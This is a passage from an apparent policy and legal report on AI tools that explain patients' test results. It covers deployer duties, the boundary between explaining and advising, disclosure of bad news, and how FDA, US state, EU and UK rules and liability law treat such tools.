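The moral case for such duties is that patients rely on the model's answers and deployers control how it works. A patient who gets a clear answer on Friday night may not look for another one. The deployer usually decides which records the model can read and how it responds to a dangerous value. A hospital that connects a model to a patient's whole chart therefore owes her more than the developer of a general chatbot owes a patient who pastes in one number.

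The table proposes eight duties on this basis. A deployer could run each test before launch and again whenever the model changes.

| Duty | Reason | Test |
|---|---|---|
| State the result faithfully | Patients may not notice errors or omissions | Compare explanations of 200 real reports with the originals, including units and hedges; then correct a result and check that the explanation changes |
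| Say what the result can't show without history | The same value may be longstanding or new | Enter a potassium of 5.3 alone; the answer should say that earlier results and medications could change its meaning |
| Ask for missing facts | Patients may not know which facts matter | Leave a new blood-pressure drug out of the first message and count how often the tool asks about medications |
| Express uncertainty | Patients may mistake a confident tone for accuracy | Collect the results that the tool called "probably harmless" and check how many were |
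| Let the patient choose how much to hear | Some people want survival figures and others don't | Ask for an explanation without a prognosis, then ask for the prognosis; only the second answer should include it |
| Direct urgent cases to care | A dangerous result may cause no symptoms | Mix values like a potassium of 6.8 with mild abnormalities; count missed emergencies and false alarms |
| Offer a record to the clinician | Doctors can't correct advice they haven't seen | Give a doctor the record and ask what the tool advised and which facts the patient supplied |
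| Serve people with limited English or health literacy | Unexplained results are hardest for them to use | Ask readers in each language what they would do next and compare the shares who answer correctly |

Few of these responsibilities are explicit legal duties today. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required that patients be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. Patients therefore learn that an AI wrote an explanation, but not whether the explanation is complete. Medical device rules and negligence law may add other obligations.

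An AI interpreter has to get the emphasis right as well as the facts. UCHealth reported that some summaries in the Colorado pilot overstated minor findings such as "mild sinus disease" and recommended unnecessary follow-up. *Using artificial intelligence to enhance patient comprehension and risk perception* surveyed 208 patients and 33 pathologists about ChatGPT's summary of a colonoscopy pathology report. Of the patients, 83% found the summary helpful, but 36% of the pathologists said it left out key clinical details. Because the study used only one report, it can't show how often such omissions happen.

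The best evidence for asking questions comes from an experiment described in the AAFP commentary. When researchers gave three chatbots ten complete medical scenarios, the chatbots identified 95% of the conditions and recommended the right management 56% of the time. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to work through the scenarios with either a chatbot or their usual source of information. With the chatbots, the figures fell to 34% and 44%, no better than in the other group. Participants often left out facts that the chatbot needed. The drop shows that a model's knowledge can be of little help without the relevant facts, though the scenarios weren't specifically about test results and newer models may ask better questions.

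Simple wording can conflict with the duty to warn. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 test on respiratory questions, Grok 4.1 wrote the shortest answers at the lowest reading level. It also fully recognized warning signs less often and was less likely to tell patients when to seek further help. The researchers don't claim that brevity caused these omissions. Still, a deployer that judged the models by reading level alone would have chosen Grok.

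An AI interpreter can help fairly safely by writing a list of questions for the patient to ask the doctor. *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* notes that such lists consistently improve recall and communication, but that most are generic paper forms. The interpreter could tailor a list to the result and write it in the patient's own language.

Sending the clinician a record of the conversation adds to a full inbox, and a patient who asked a chatbot whether to trust her doctor may not want the doctor to read what she wrote. A short summary that she can approve or refuse seems better than an automatic transcript. The tool also shouldn't tell her that the doctor knows about a problem just because it sent a summary, since one that arrives on a Friday night may not be read right away.

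### Explaining and advising

One view is that an AI interpreter should only define terms and describe trends. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* recommends steering patients toward requests like "Explain X" and away from "Do I have Z?" or "Should I take medication A?" This limit makes sense because the tool can't examine anyone and often lacks the patient's history. *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care* also warns that patients may mistake the tool's output for authoritative medical advice.

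The objection to a tool that only explains results is that a patient usually wants to know more than what the words mean. Suppose her LDL cholesterol is 165 mg/dL, flagged as high. She would learn from the tool that LDL contributes to the buildup of fat in arteries and that hers was 150 two years ago, but she also wants to know whether to do anything about it. That depends largely on her overall risk of a heart attack or stroke, which depends on her age, blood pressure, smoking and other factors. A doctor might discuss diet with a healthy 30-year-old and prescribe a statin to a 62-year-old smoker with diabetes, although both have an LDL of 165.

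But an LDL of 165 isn't urgent, so she probably loses little by waiting a few weeks to ask her doctor about treatment. Bad advice could do more harm than the wait. Jason Goldman, a Florida internist, says patients have used chatbot conversations to justify stopping lifesaving cholesterol medication, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*.

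An AI interpreter can also mislead patients by refusing to go beyond the number. If a patient takes a statin and her LDL is 80, with no flag, such a tool will call the result normal, and she may conclude that she no longer needs the drug that lowered it.

An accurate definition of a term in a test report can still mislead a patient. In a biopsy report, "suspicious for malignancy" usually means that the pathologist saw signs of cancer but not enough to confirm it. A patient who gets only this definition might take "not confirmed" as good news. But in the standard reporting system for thyroid needle biopsies, about three quarters of the nodules in this category that surgeons remove turn out to be cancer. The same words in a radiology report may indicate a very different probability of cancer.

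A useful explanation would say that the report doesn't confirm cancer but makes it a serious possibility, and that doctors usually arrange more tests or a specialist's opinion. It would tell the patient to call the clinic on the next working day rather than wait for a routine appointment, but it shouldn't tell her to have her thyroid removed.

In both examples, it seems reasonable for the tool to advise the patient whom to contact and how soon, while leaving diagnosis and treatment to a clinician. This line is easier to apply than one between explaining and advising, because explanations also influence decisions. *Accountability for large language models in health care* makes this point about consent to treatment, noting that the order and emphasis of information can affect a patient's choice. The colonoscopy study also had ChatGPT give the report a numerical "concern level". A patient could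 easily use that number to decide whether to call her doctor, even though it may look like an explanation.

The American College of Radiology similarly defines an interpretation by its content and the thinking behind it, not by where it appears or whether it is a draft. The College was writing about nurses, technologists and other staff who aren't physicians, but by the same principle, a "not medical advice" label wouldn't turn a chatbot's advice into explanation.

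A tool that advises on timing has to judge urgency, which models have done with mixed success. The AMA says people should never use AI tools in emergencies. That is sensible advice for someone with chest pain, but a patient who feels well may not know that a potassium of 6.8 can be an emergency.

### Whether to hold back bad news

The AMA's ethics code doesn't allow doctors to withhold information from a patient without her knowledge or consent, except in emergencies when she can't make an informed decision. An AI interpreter has even less justification for leaving cancer out of its explanation to spare her, because it usually knows less about her than her doctor does and she can read the full report herself. If she finds "carcinoma" there, she may also stop trusting the interpreter's advice to call the clinic.

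The code does let doctors give information gradually, at a pace that suits the patient. It encourages them to ask about her preferences, preferably before the information is available, which could happen when they order the test. An AI interpreter could state the main finding and then ask whether she wants to hear about treatment or survival. It could also honor her earlier choice to hear results from a doctor first, as long as she can change her mind.

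An AI interpreter should still give an urgent warning to a patient who has asked not to see her results. If a blood count suggests acute leukemia, the tool should tell her that she needs medical care the same day. It can leave out the reason unless she asks for it.

Where state law delays the release of cancer reports, an assistant inside a patient portal with access to the whole chart could reveal a report that the portal is still withholding. The assistant should discuss only released results and tell patients that it is limited to those, without claiming that no other results exist. A deployer can test this by putting a withheld report in a dummy chart and asking the assistant whether anything new has arrived.

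Some organizations want to delay the release of test results. The AMA (2021) supported flexibility for brief embargoes so that doctors could coordinate care and discuss complex findings. Novant Health's *Immediate Test Results Policy Resources*, written for policymakers, says that patients have suffered psychological harm from reading serious diagnoses without a clinician's help. These are arguments for involving a clinician, not for letting a chatbot hide bad news in a report the patient already has.

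### Where medical bodies, laboratories and developers disagree

The AMA's positions are hard to reconcile. In May 2026 it recommended five prompts for patients, including one that asks a chatbot to explain a diagnosis in simple words. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that AMA delegates voted in June to push for rules on autonomous and semiautonomous AI in health care, including a requirement that such tools operate at the treating physician's direction. It isn't clear whether this requirement would apply to a chatbot that a patient uses on her own. If it did, it could rule out the use that the May prompts encourage.

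The AMA also gives patients conflicting advice about what to share. In a March handout, the AMA (2026) tells them never to enter "personal, private information" into an AI tool, but one of the May prompts calls for their age, gender and lifestyle. In the AMA's *Four AI prompts to help prepare for your doctor’s appointment*, the physician Wachter says AI does better the more context it has. Patients can follow most of this advice by removing identifying details first, as Salmi suggests, but the handout doesn't distinguish those details from other personal information.

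ECRI, a nonprofit that works on patient safety, is more wary of chatbots. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* ranks their misuse as the top hazard for 2026 and advises users to always check answers with a knowledgeable source. That is good advice, but it's hard to follow on a Friday night, when most doctors' offices are closed. ECRI's *Examining the greatest health technology threats of 2026* adds that large language models are not designed for health care. This is less true now that OpenAI and others have built products for health questions.

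Laboratory specialists disagree about who should check AI explanations of test results. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* argues that qualified laboratory professionals should review AI interpretations before they affect a patient's care. The pathologist Eric Steimetz and colleagues found significant errors in pathology reports that chatbots had simplified. Steimetz (2025) recommends that patients consult health care providers to interpret their reports until the tools improve.

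If a laboratory released 10,000 results a day and each explanation took one minute to check, reviewing them all would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 professionals working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing a random sample, along with every explanation of a critical value, would be more realistic. But explanations of critical values would have to reach patients immediately, so reviewers could only correct mistakes in them afterward.

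Laboratory leaders were divided at a June roundtable organized by the pathology magazine CAP TODAY (2026). Diana Kremitske of Geisinger advised caution about clinical interpretation without a physician's oversight. Walter Henricks said Cleveland Clinic links to reference material rather than commenting on individual results, and doesn't want to interfere with what treating physicians tell their patients. Dwayne Breining of Northwell Health was more interested in a chatbot for pathology reports, partly because "No one has to do extra work." Moira Larsen of MedStar Health doubted that her pathologists had time to build and check such tools.

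Some pathologists see explaining their reports as part of their job. Mirza (2026), in *The Third Reader*, argues that pathologists are responsible for making sure patients can understand their reports. According to another roundtable participant, the College of American Pathologists has asked one of its members to create patient-friendly reports. Henricks pointed out that nobody pays pathologists for this work.

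Developers officially limit their tools to explanation and support. OpenAI and Anthropic say people shouldn't use their chatbots to diagnose medical conditions, according to an Associated Press story in The Republic. But OpenAI also says its GPT-5.6 Sol model can help patients consider the options their doctor has discussed, which is close to treatment advice.

Patients have a different perspective on what needs explaining. Liz Salmi wants developers to create AI tools with patients. She told UCHealth that she took offense when she first read "unremarkable" in one of her MRI reports, and only later learned that it meant normal.

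## How regulators treat AI interpreters

Software that tells patients what their results mean for their health can count as a medical device under US law, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have to review it before anyone sells it. But the FDA does not appear to have reviewed any of the consumer chatbots that now explain test results. Their developers present them as sources of information, and the agency chooses not to enforce its rules against much low-risk software. In August 2026 the FDA asked the public how it should evaluate medical devices that use generative AI, but it hasn't proposed any rules. State laws mainly require clinics to say when AI wrote a message. EU device law lacks the US exemption for software that advises clinicians, but the EU's extra duties for high-risk AI won't apply before December 2027.

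### When software is a device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. FDA puts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices can go on sale without review. For most Class II devices, the maker must show FDA that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices usually need clinical evidence and full approval.

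The same AI model can be part of a medical device in one product and not in another. In its August paper, FDA wrote that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to the regulatory consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Quest's assistant, which exists to explain laboratory results, more clearly has a medical purpose than a general chatbot that also helps with taxes and recipes. Health in ChatGPT is somewhere between the two, because OpenAI invites people to connect their hospital records to it but tells them not to use it for diagnosis.

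A disclaimer like OpenAI's is evidence of what the maker intends, but FDA can also consider the product's design and how the company promotes it. The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises companies to examine realistic outputs and conversations as well as their own claims.

### The exemption for clinicians' software

The 21st Century Cures Act, which also banned information blocking, removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. One of them is clinical decision support, which helps clinicians decide what to do for a patient. FDA Law Blog's *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation* (2017) and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reproduce the wording of the exemption. Software must meet all four criteria:

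1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a device that tests blood or other samples, or a pattern or signal from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
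4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely mainly on the software to make a decision about a patient.

An AI interpreter for patients could meet the first two criteria. FDA has treated a single laboratory value as medical information and a continuous stream of readings, such as a glucose sensor's, as a signal. A radiology report is text, although software that read the scan itself would fail the first criterion. But a tool that advises patients fails the third criterion, because a patient is not a health care professional, and it fails the fourth for the same reason. A doctor can check a suggestion against the chart and her own training, but a patient who needs the explanation usually can't.

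FDA can regulate software outside the exemption only if it meets the definition of a device. Software that recommends treatment to patients usually does. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory".

In a 2019 draft guidance, FDA proposed not to enforce device rules against some software that helped patients with non-serious conditions, as long as the patients could evaluate the basis for its advice. FDA left this out of the final guidance in 2022. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, objected to that guidance for other reasons. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics argued that FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute. FDA replaced the 2022 guidance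 on 6 January 2026.

A clinician-reviewed draft has a much better chance of qualifying for the exemption because the physician can check it against the chart. A physician who sends drafts without reading them relies entirely on the software, but the exemption depends on how the maker intends people to use it, so a few careless users probably wouldn't remove the exemption. The same sentence about a patient's cholesterol could therefore be exempt if the software drafts it for her doctor to review, but part of a medical device if an app shows it directly to her.

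### Display, wellness and enforcement discretion

Another exemption in the Cures Act applies to patients' software as well as clinicians'. It covers software that stores, transfers or displays laboratory results and general background information about the test, but not software intended to interpret or analyze the results. A portal can therefore show an LDL cholesterol of 165 mg/dL with a flag and a paragraph on what LDL is. An AI interpreter that explains why the patient's LDL has risen since last year probably isn't exempt. FDA can also withdraw the exemption from a particular kind of software if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely.

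The Act also exempts software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Labcorp's "lifestyle considerations" might qualify if they are advice that would suit anyone, such as to exercise more. The exemption would be harder to apply to a diet meant to lower a particular patient's LDL.

FDA revised its guidance on wellness products on the same day as its guidance on decision support. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency said it would not focus on wellness products that measure things like blood glucose and blood pressure. One condition, described in Mondaq's *FDA Relaxes Restrictions Over Wearables and AI Decision Making Tools*, is that the product must not provide ongoing alerts or monitoring intended to manage a disease. A watch that shows its wearer's blood pressure may qualify, but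 an assistant that alerts a patient with diabetes whenever his blood sugar is out of control probably doesn't.

FDA can also choose not to enforce its rules against software that is legally a device, which is called enforcement discretion. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019) applies it to programs that use a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a provider. An AI interpreter that advises a patient to call a doctor this week does something similar with a laboratory value. However, FDA wrote the policy with fixed checklists in mind, which always give the same answer for the same symptoms. Companies can't count on enforcement discretion permanently, because FDA can change its policy without a new law.

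### What the January guidances leave open

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which FDA reissued on 29 January, covers software for health care professionals. The biggest change, according to Mondaq, is that FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements on software that gives a clinician only one option, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This helps tools like Stanford's, whose drafts might reasonably say that a high potassium result needs a repeat test without listing alternatives.

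Consumer tools get much less attention. An earlier version of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* said that existing digital health policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. In practice, developers have to go by the 2019 policy, which predates the chatbots they are building. Neither of the January guidances explains whether a "not for diagnosis" disclaimer is enough for a product that reads hospital records, or at what point describing a trend becomes interpreting it.

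### One cholesterol result, four outputs

The table shows how US law would probably treat four outputs an AI interpreter might give a patient who asks about an LDL of 165. The FDA has not ruled on any of them.

| Output | Shown to the patient | Shown only to her doctor |
|---|---|---|
| "LDL is a form of cholesterol that can build up in arteries." | Not a device, since this is general background | Not a device |
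| "Your LDL is above the laboratory's range." | Not a device if the tool repeats the laboratory's flag; unclear if it makes its own comparison | Exempt |
| "Your risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years is about 20%." | Device software, though FDA might not enforce the rules | Exempt or under enforcement discretion, if the doctor can check how the software got the figure |
| "You should start taking a statin." | Device software that would need review | Exempt or under enforcement discretion, on the same condition |

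For LDL, laboratories often print a recommended level instead of a reference range that includes 95% of healthy people, because many people who feel well have levels high enough to increase their risk of heart disease. Comparing a patient's value with the recommended level therefore already gives some information about her health. Still, a tool that only repeats what the laboratory printed is displaying a result, and FDA would have little reason to object.

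The third output gives no instruction, and FDA's August paper uses a cardiovascular risk score as an example of information that doesn't direct anyone to act. But if the tool added that doctors usually prescribe a statin at this level of risk, the patient would probably take that as a recommendation, even without the word "should".

For the fourth, a patient needs a prescription to start a statin, which gives a doctor a chance to correct bad advice, but the patient can stop taking one without anyone's approval. "You can stop your statin" is therefore riskier than "you should start a statin", although both are advice about treatment.

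A patient could get all four outputs in one conversation by asking more questions. The FDA regulates software by function, which works well for an app with a separate risk calculator, but a chatbot's functions aren't separated. Its developer would have to keep it from giving treatment advice or be ready to justify the whole product as a medical device.

### FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't propose any policy change. FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to do what the paper describes.

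Many companies had expected FDA to release draft guidance rather than a discussion paper. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents came years later.

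The paper proposes judging the risk of each function by how independently the software acts and how much harm could result if someone relies on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information without directing anyone to act, to directing action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting entirely on its own. Harm ranges from limited to severe.

Innolitics describes some of FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department and advising a patient how to adjust an insulin dose are both high-risk, even though the software only provides words. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would be less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

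The FDA treats the difference between informing and directing as a matter of degree. According to Hall Render, an output can become more directive as it gets more specific or personal, and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The agency also asks how to assess conversations that begin with general information and gradually turn into recommendations.

An AI interpreter for test results is hard to place on these axes because the potential harm depends on the result. "Ask your doctor about this at your next visit" is reasonable advice for many patients with a potassium of 5.3, but could be fatal for one with a potassium of 6.8. The developer doesn't know in advance which result a patient will enter, so a cautious regulator would judge the tool by the most dangerous results it accepts.

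The FDA is considering whether software carries more risk when it is meant for patients than when the same software is meant for clinicians. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is concerned because patients may be less able to tell whether an output is reliable. The studies of AI-simplified reports support this concern, since readers rated summaries highly even though some contained errors.

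The paper also counts both under-triage and over-triage as harms. This is sensible for test results, where false alarms could easily outnumber real emergencies. But the two axes could create a bad incentive if FDA used them to decide how much evidence a developer needs. Telling a patient to go to an emergency department is more directive than defining potassium, so it would require more evidence. A company could avoid that requirement by removing advice about urgency, which would leave a patient with a potassium level of 6.8 worse off. FDA could prevent this by treating a missing warning as an error even in a tool that its developer presents as purely educational.

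### How FDA might test and monitor these tools

FDA proposes evaluating generative AI partly the way medicine evaluates doctors. Medical schools and licensing boards test a doctor's knowledge and judgment on a selection of the cases she might see, and more senior doctors then watch her work with patients. For software, the first stage would be benchmarking, or running the product through many test cases without patients. Innolitics lists ten areas that FDA might test, and the table applies seven of them to test results.

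| Area | What FDA might examine | A possible test case |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing danger | Missed emergencies, false alarms and false reassurance | A potassium of 6.8 in someone who feels well |
| Staying within its purpose | Drift during long chats, and refusing too much | A patient who asks what LDL is, then what dose of statin to take |
| Expressing uncertainty | False confidence | A genetic variant of uncertain significance |
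| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, and settling on an answer too early | A new blood-pressure drug that the patient doesn't mention at first |
| Handling numbers | Unit conversions and implausible values | A glucose of 18 with no unit |
| Communicating | Health literacy and excessive trust in the software | A "positive" biopsy |
| Consistency | Repeated runs, rewording and the order of information | The same blood count with its values in a different order |

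Developers would have to test the finished product as patients will use it, not just the underlying model. Quest would need to test its own assistant, with its instructions and its limit of 20 results, rather than rely on Google's tests of Gemini. This matters because, in retests of the Mount Sinai emergency cases, the same models' under-triage rates changed substantially with the wording of the cases and the answer format the researchers allowed.

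The second stage, clinical confirmation, would check the product under realistic conditions. FDA describes five approaches:

- running the software on past patients' data
- running it alongside real care without showing anyone the output ("shadow deployment")
- having actors play patients
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases
- running a prospective study, which could be a randomized trial

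The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. Shadow deployment seems well suited to AI interpreters, because a hospital could generate an explanation for every new result and have clinicians check a sample before patients saw any. It wouldn't show how patients respond to the explanations, so at least some products would also need a study with real readers.

Finding enough emergencies is a bigger problem. To be 95% confident that a tool misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, its developer would have to test it on 299 without a miss, because 0.99<sup>299</sup> is just under 0.05. If one result in 1,000 is an emergency, a hospital would have to run the tool on about 300,000 results to find that many. Vanderbilt's patients read nearly 830,000 common laboratory results in 2024, so a large health system could do this in less than five months. A small company would probably need a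 hospital partner or a collection of past emergencies.

For questions with no single right answer, FDA suggests comparing the software with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. The same explanation could meet one standard but not the other. A panel with time to discuss a borderline potassium result might mention several possible causes that a busy doctor would leave out of a short message.

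In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already have to do. Lenz also points out that the paper skips an earlier step, in which developers set the requirements a product must meet. Tests of a laboratory assistant would depend heavily on that step. If nobody has decided whether the assistant should warn patients about dangerous values, testers can't tell whether a missing warning is a failure.

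FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the developer monitors it closely afterward. The developer might repeat the benchmarks regularly, pay independent clinicians to review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly favors this trade, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of the model. The consultancy sells regulatory services to developers, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Lenz notes that FDA has suggested similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them.

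Patient outcomes are especially hard to monitor for consumer chatbots. A clinician who reviews a conversation can see that the tool told someone with a potassium of 6.8 to wait, but not whether the patient went to hospital anyway or died. A health system could look up the outcome in its own records, but the developer of a general chatbot usually couldn't unless the patient returned to the chat or had connected records that were kept up to date.

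Many AI interpreters also depend on models that another company can update. FDA asks how device makers should detect these changes, and suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file describing the model's training data, known failures and planned updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications. FDA's acceptance of the file would not authorize the model for any medical use, so each device maker would still have to show that its own product works.

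### What the comments ask for

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, counted more than 500 comments, whose advice varied widely (*GenAI*). The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight (*AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*). Other provider groups want FDA to hold developers responsible for how their products perform (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

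Business groups mostly like the two axes but want clearer definitions. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out that developers and FDA's own reviewers could easily disagree about which outputs direct action. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and warns that sharp category boundaries would encourage companies to design around them instead of reducing risk.

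The Chamber opposes treating software as riskier just because patients use it. It argues that risk depends on how an output leads to a medical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews the output first. This argument works well for a tool that prepares questions for an appointment, but less well for one that explains results on a Friday night, when the patient decides alone whether to seek care at all.

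ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth providers, wants FDA to compare AI with the care that patients would realistically get without it. According to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026), the group argues that patients in rural and poor areas may otherwise wait several months or get no care. Similarly, patients without an AI interpreter often read their test results alone in the portal. But many could also call an on-call doctor or a nurse line. If an AI interpreter persuades them not to, comparing it with reading alone would make it look safer than it is.

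FDA does not seem to have responded to the comments with a proposal. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, and that the glucose-sensor company Dexcom launched a generative AI feature without a premarket submission. Innolitics, however, cites a product from the company UpDoc that FDA cleared in December 2025 and that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, because UpDoc's model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol governs the clinical part.

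AI interpreters could use a similar design. Fixed rules would classify a potassium of 6.8 as needing emergency care, and the model would explain why in language the patient understands. Regulators could check the rules directly, but the developer would still have to test whether the model's wording weakened the warning.

### State laws on disclosure and impersonation

States regulate medical practice and consumer protection, so they can act without deciding whether the software is a medical device. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. They must tell patients that AI generated the message and how to reach a human. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or portal message and throughout an online chat.

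The law doesn't require a notice if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message, so a California patient may never learn that AI drafted it. This exception gives providers a reason to review messages, but the statute doesn't specify how careful the review must be, and a physician who glances at a draft for five seconds might qualify.

AB 3030 doesn't appear to cover a consumer chatbot that a patient uses on her own, because the developer is not a clinic. An assistant run by a laboratory may not be covered either, since the statute doesn't list laboratories. People who use either kind usually know they're talking to software, so they need the notice less than someone who receives a message under her doctor's name.

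California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies to developers. It bans AI products from using titles or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed professional is providing the care or advice, and the state's licensing boards can enforce it. A chatbot could violate the law by introducing itself as "your radiologist". It could still explain a radiology report under the law, which doesn't require the explanation to be correct.

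Texas has a broader disclosure rule for clinicians. Since September 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations based on a patient's record, have had to review the AI's output and tell patients they use AI. Reviewing the output doesn't exempt them from telling the patient, as it does in California. It is less clear whether putting a result into plain language counts as a diagnostic purpose. A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI systems used in a patient's care, normally by the date of the first treatment.

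In Utah, licensed professionals must disclose their use of generative AI when it collects sensitive information and gives personal advice that someone might rely on for a major decision, such as a medical one. Illinois and Nevada passed stricter laws in 2025, but these restrict AI only in mental health care, so they don't affect its use to explain a blood test.

### The European Union

EU law treats software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment. As in the United States, the manufacturer's claims matter, so a general chatbot with no stated medical purpose may fall outside the law. But the EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for decision support, so software that recommends a statin is a device whether a doctor or a patient reads the recommendation.

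AI interpreters fall under one of two regulations, depending on the information they use. A tool that works only from laboratory results probably falls under the regulation for in vitro diagnostics, which covers tests on samples from the body. A tool that explains scans, or relies mainly on information such as blood pressure and smoking, would come under the general device regulation.

Under the general regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and Class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, an independent organization called a notified body must assess the manufacturer before the product goes on sale. Most software that interprets laboratory results for a medical purpose would probably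 need this assessment under the diagnostics regulation too.

For the cholesterol result, defining LDL would not make the software a medical device, and simply displaying the laboratory's flag probably wouldn't either. Estimating heart risk or advising a statin probably would, and both functions would probably need outside assessment. A developer could offer the risk estimate to American doctors without FDA review and still need a notified body's assessment to sell the same software in Germany.

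The EU's AI Act adds to these requirements. It generally classes AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, check the quality of their data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties for medical devices until 2 August 2028.

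Some AI interpreters might have to comply earlier. The Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, and the duties for systems on that list begin on 2 December 2027. Lawmakers probably had ambulance dispatchers and emergency departments in mind, but a tool that reads a potassium of 6.8 and decides whether the patient should go to hospital does something similar. A developer that advertised this would struggle to argue that the list didn't apply.

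Tools that answer immediately will be difficult for humans to oversee. Regulators might not let clinicians review only a sample of explanations of urgent results, even if the clinicians could switch the tool off when they found a dangerous pattern.

The rules may also change before they apply. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising device law to put some medical software in lower risk classes and reduce overlap with the AI Act.

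### The United Kingdom

Great Britain has no general AI law like the EU's. It regulates medical software under 2002 rules based on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows current EU device law. The 2002 rules place much standalone software in the lowest class, so manufacturers can often declare for themselves that it complies. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to move some of this software into higher classes.

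In a 2023 blog post, the MHRA said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer doesn't claim that people can use it for medical purposes. A model developed or adapted for a medical purpose probably would be one. On that reasoning, a patient who pastes her cholesterol result into a general chatbot is probably not using a medical device, but a laboratory that sold the same model as an interpreter of cholesterol results might be supplying one.

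In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which listen to appointments and write notes, NHS England took the fairly strict view that software is probably a medical device if it uses generative AI to summarize the conversation, but probably not if it only transcribes speech. Summarizing a blood test for a patient is similar, though the guidance doesn't cover it.

In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. Regulating AI interpreters may be less urgent in England than in the United States for tests ordered by general practitioners, because the NHS App generally shows those results only after the practice has reviewed them. Patients can still ask a chatbot what their doctor's comment on a result means.

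## Who is liable when an explanation causes harm

If an AI interpreter wrongly calls a result harmless and a patient's cancer goes untreated for months, the easiest person to sue is usually the ordering clinician, who had a duty to follow up on the result regardless of what the software told the patient. Suing the developer is harder. No US court appears to have decided whether a developer is liable for a wrong explanation of a test result. The most similar lawsuit, filed against OpenAI in July 2026, has produced no reported ruling. In the EU, liability rules that cover software apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

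### What a patient has to prove

A patient suing for negligence must prove four elements: the defendant owed them a duty of care (duty), the defendant acted less carefully than that duty required (breach), the breach caused harm (causation), and the harm is of a kind the law compensates, such as injury or lost earnings (damage). When the defendant is a doctor, the claim is for malpractice. The court compares the doctor's conduct with what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done, which the patient usually needs an expert witness to establish.

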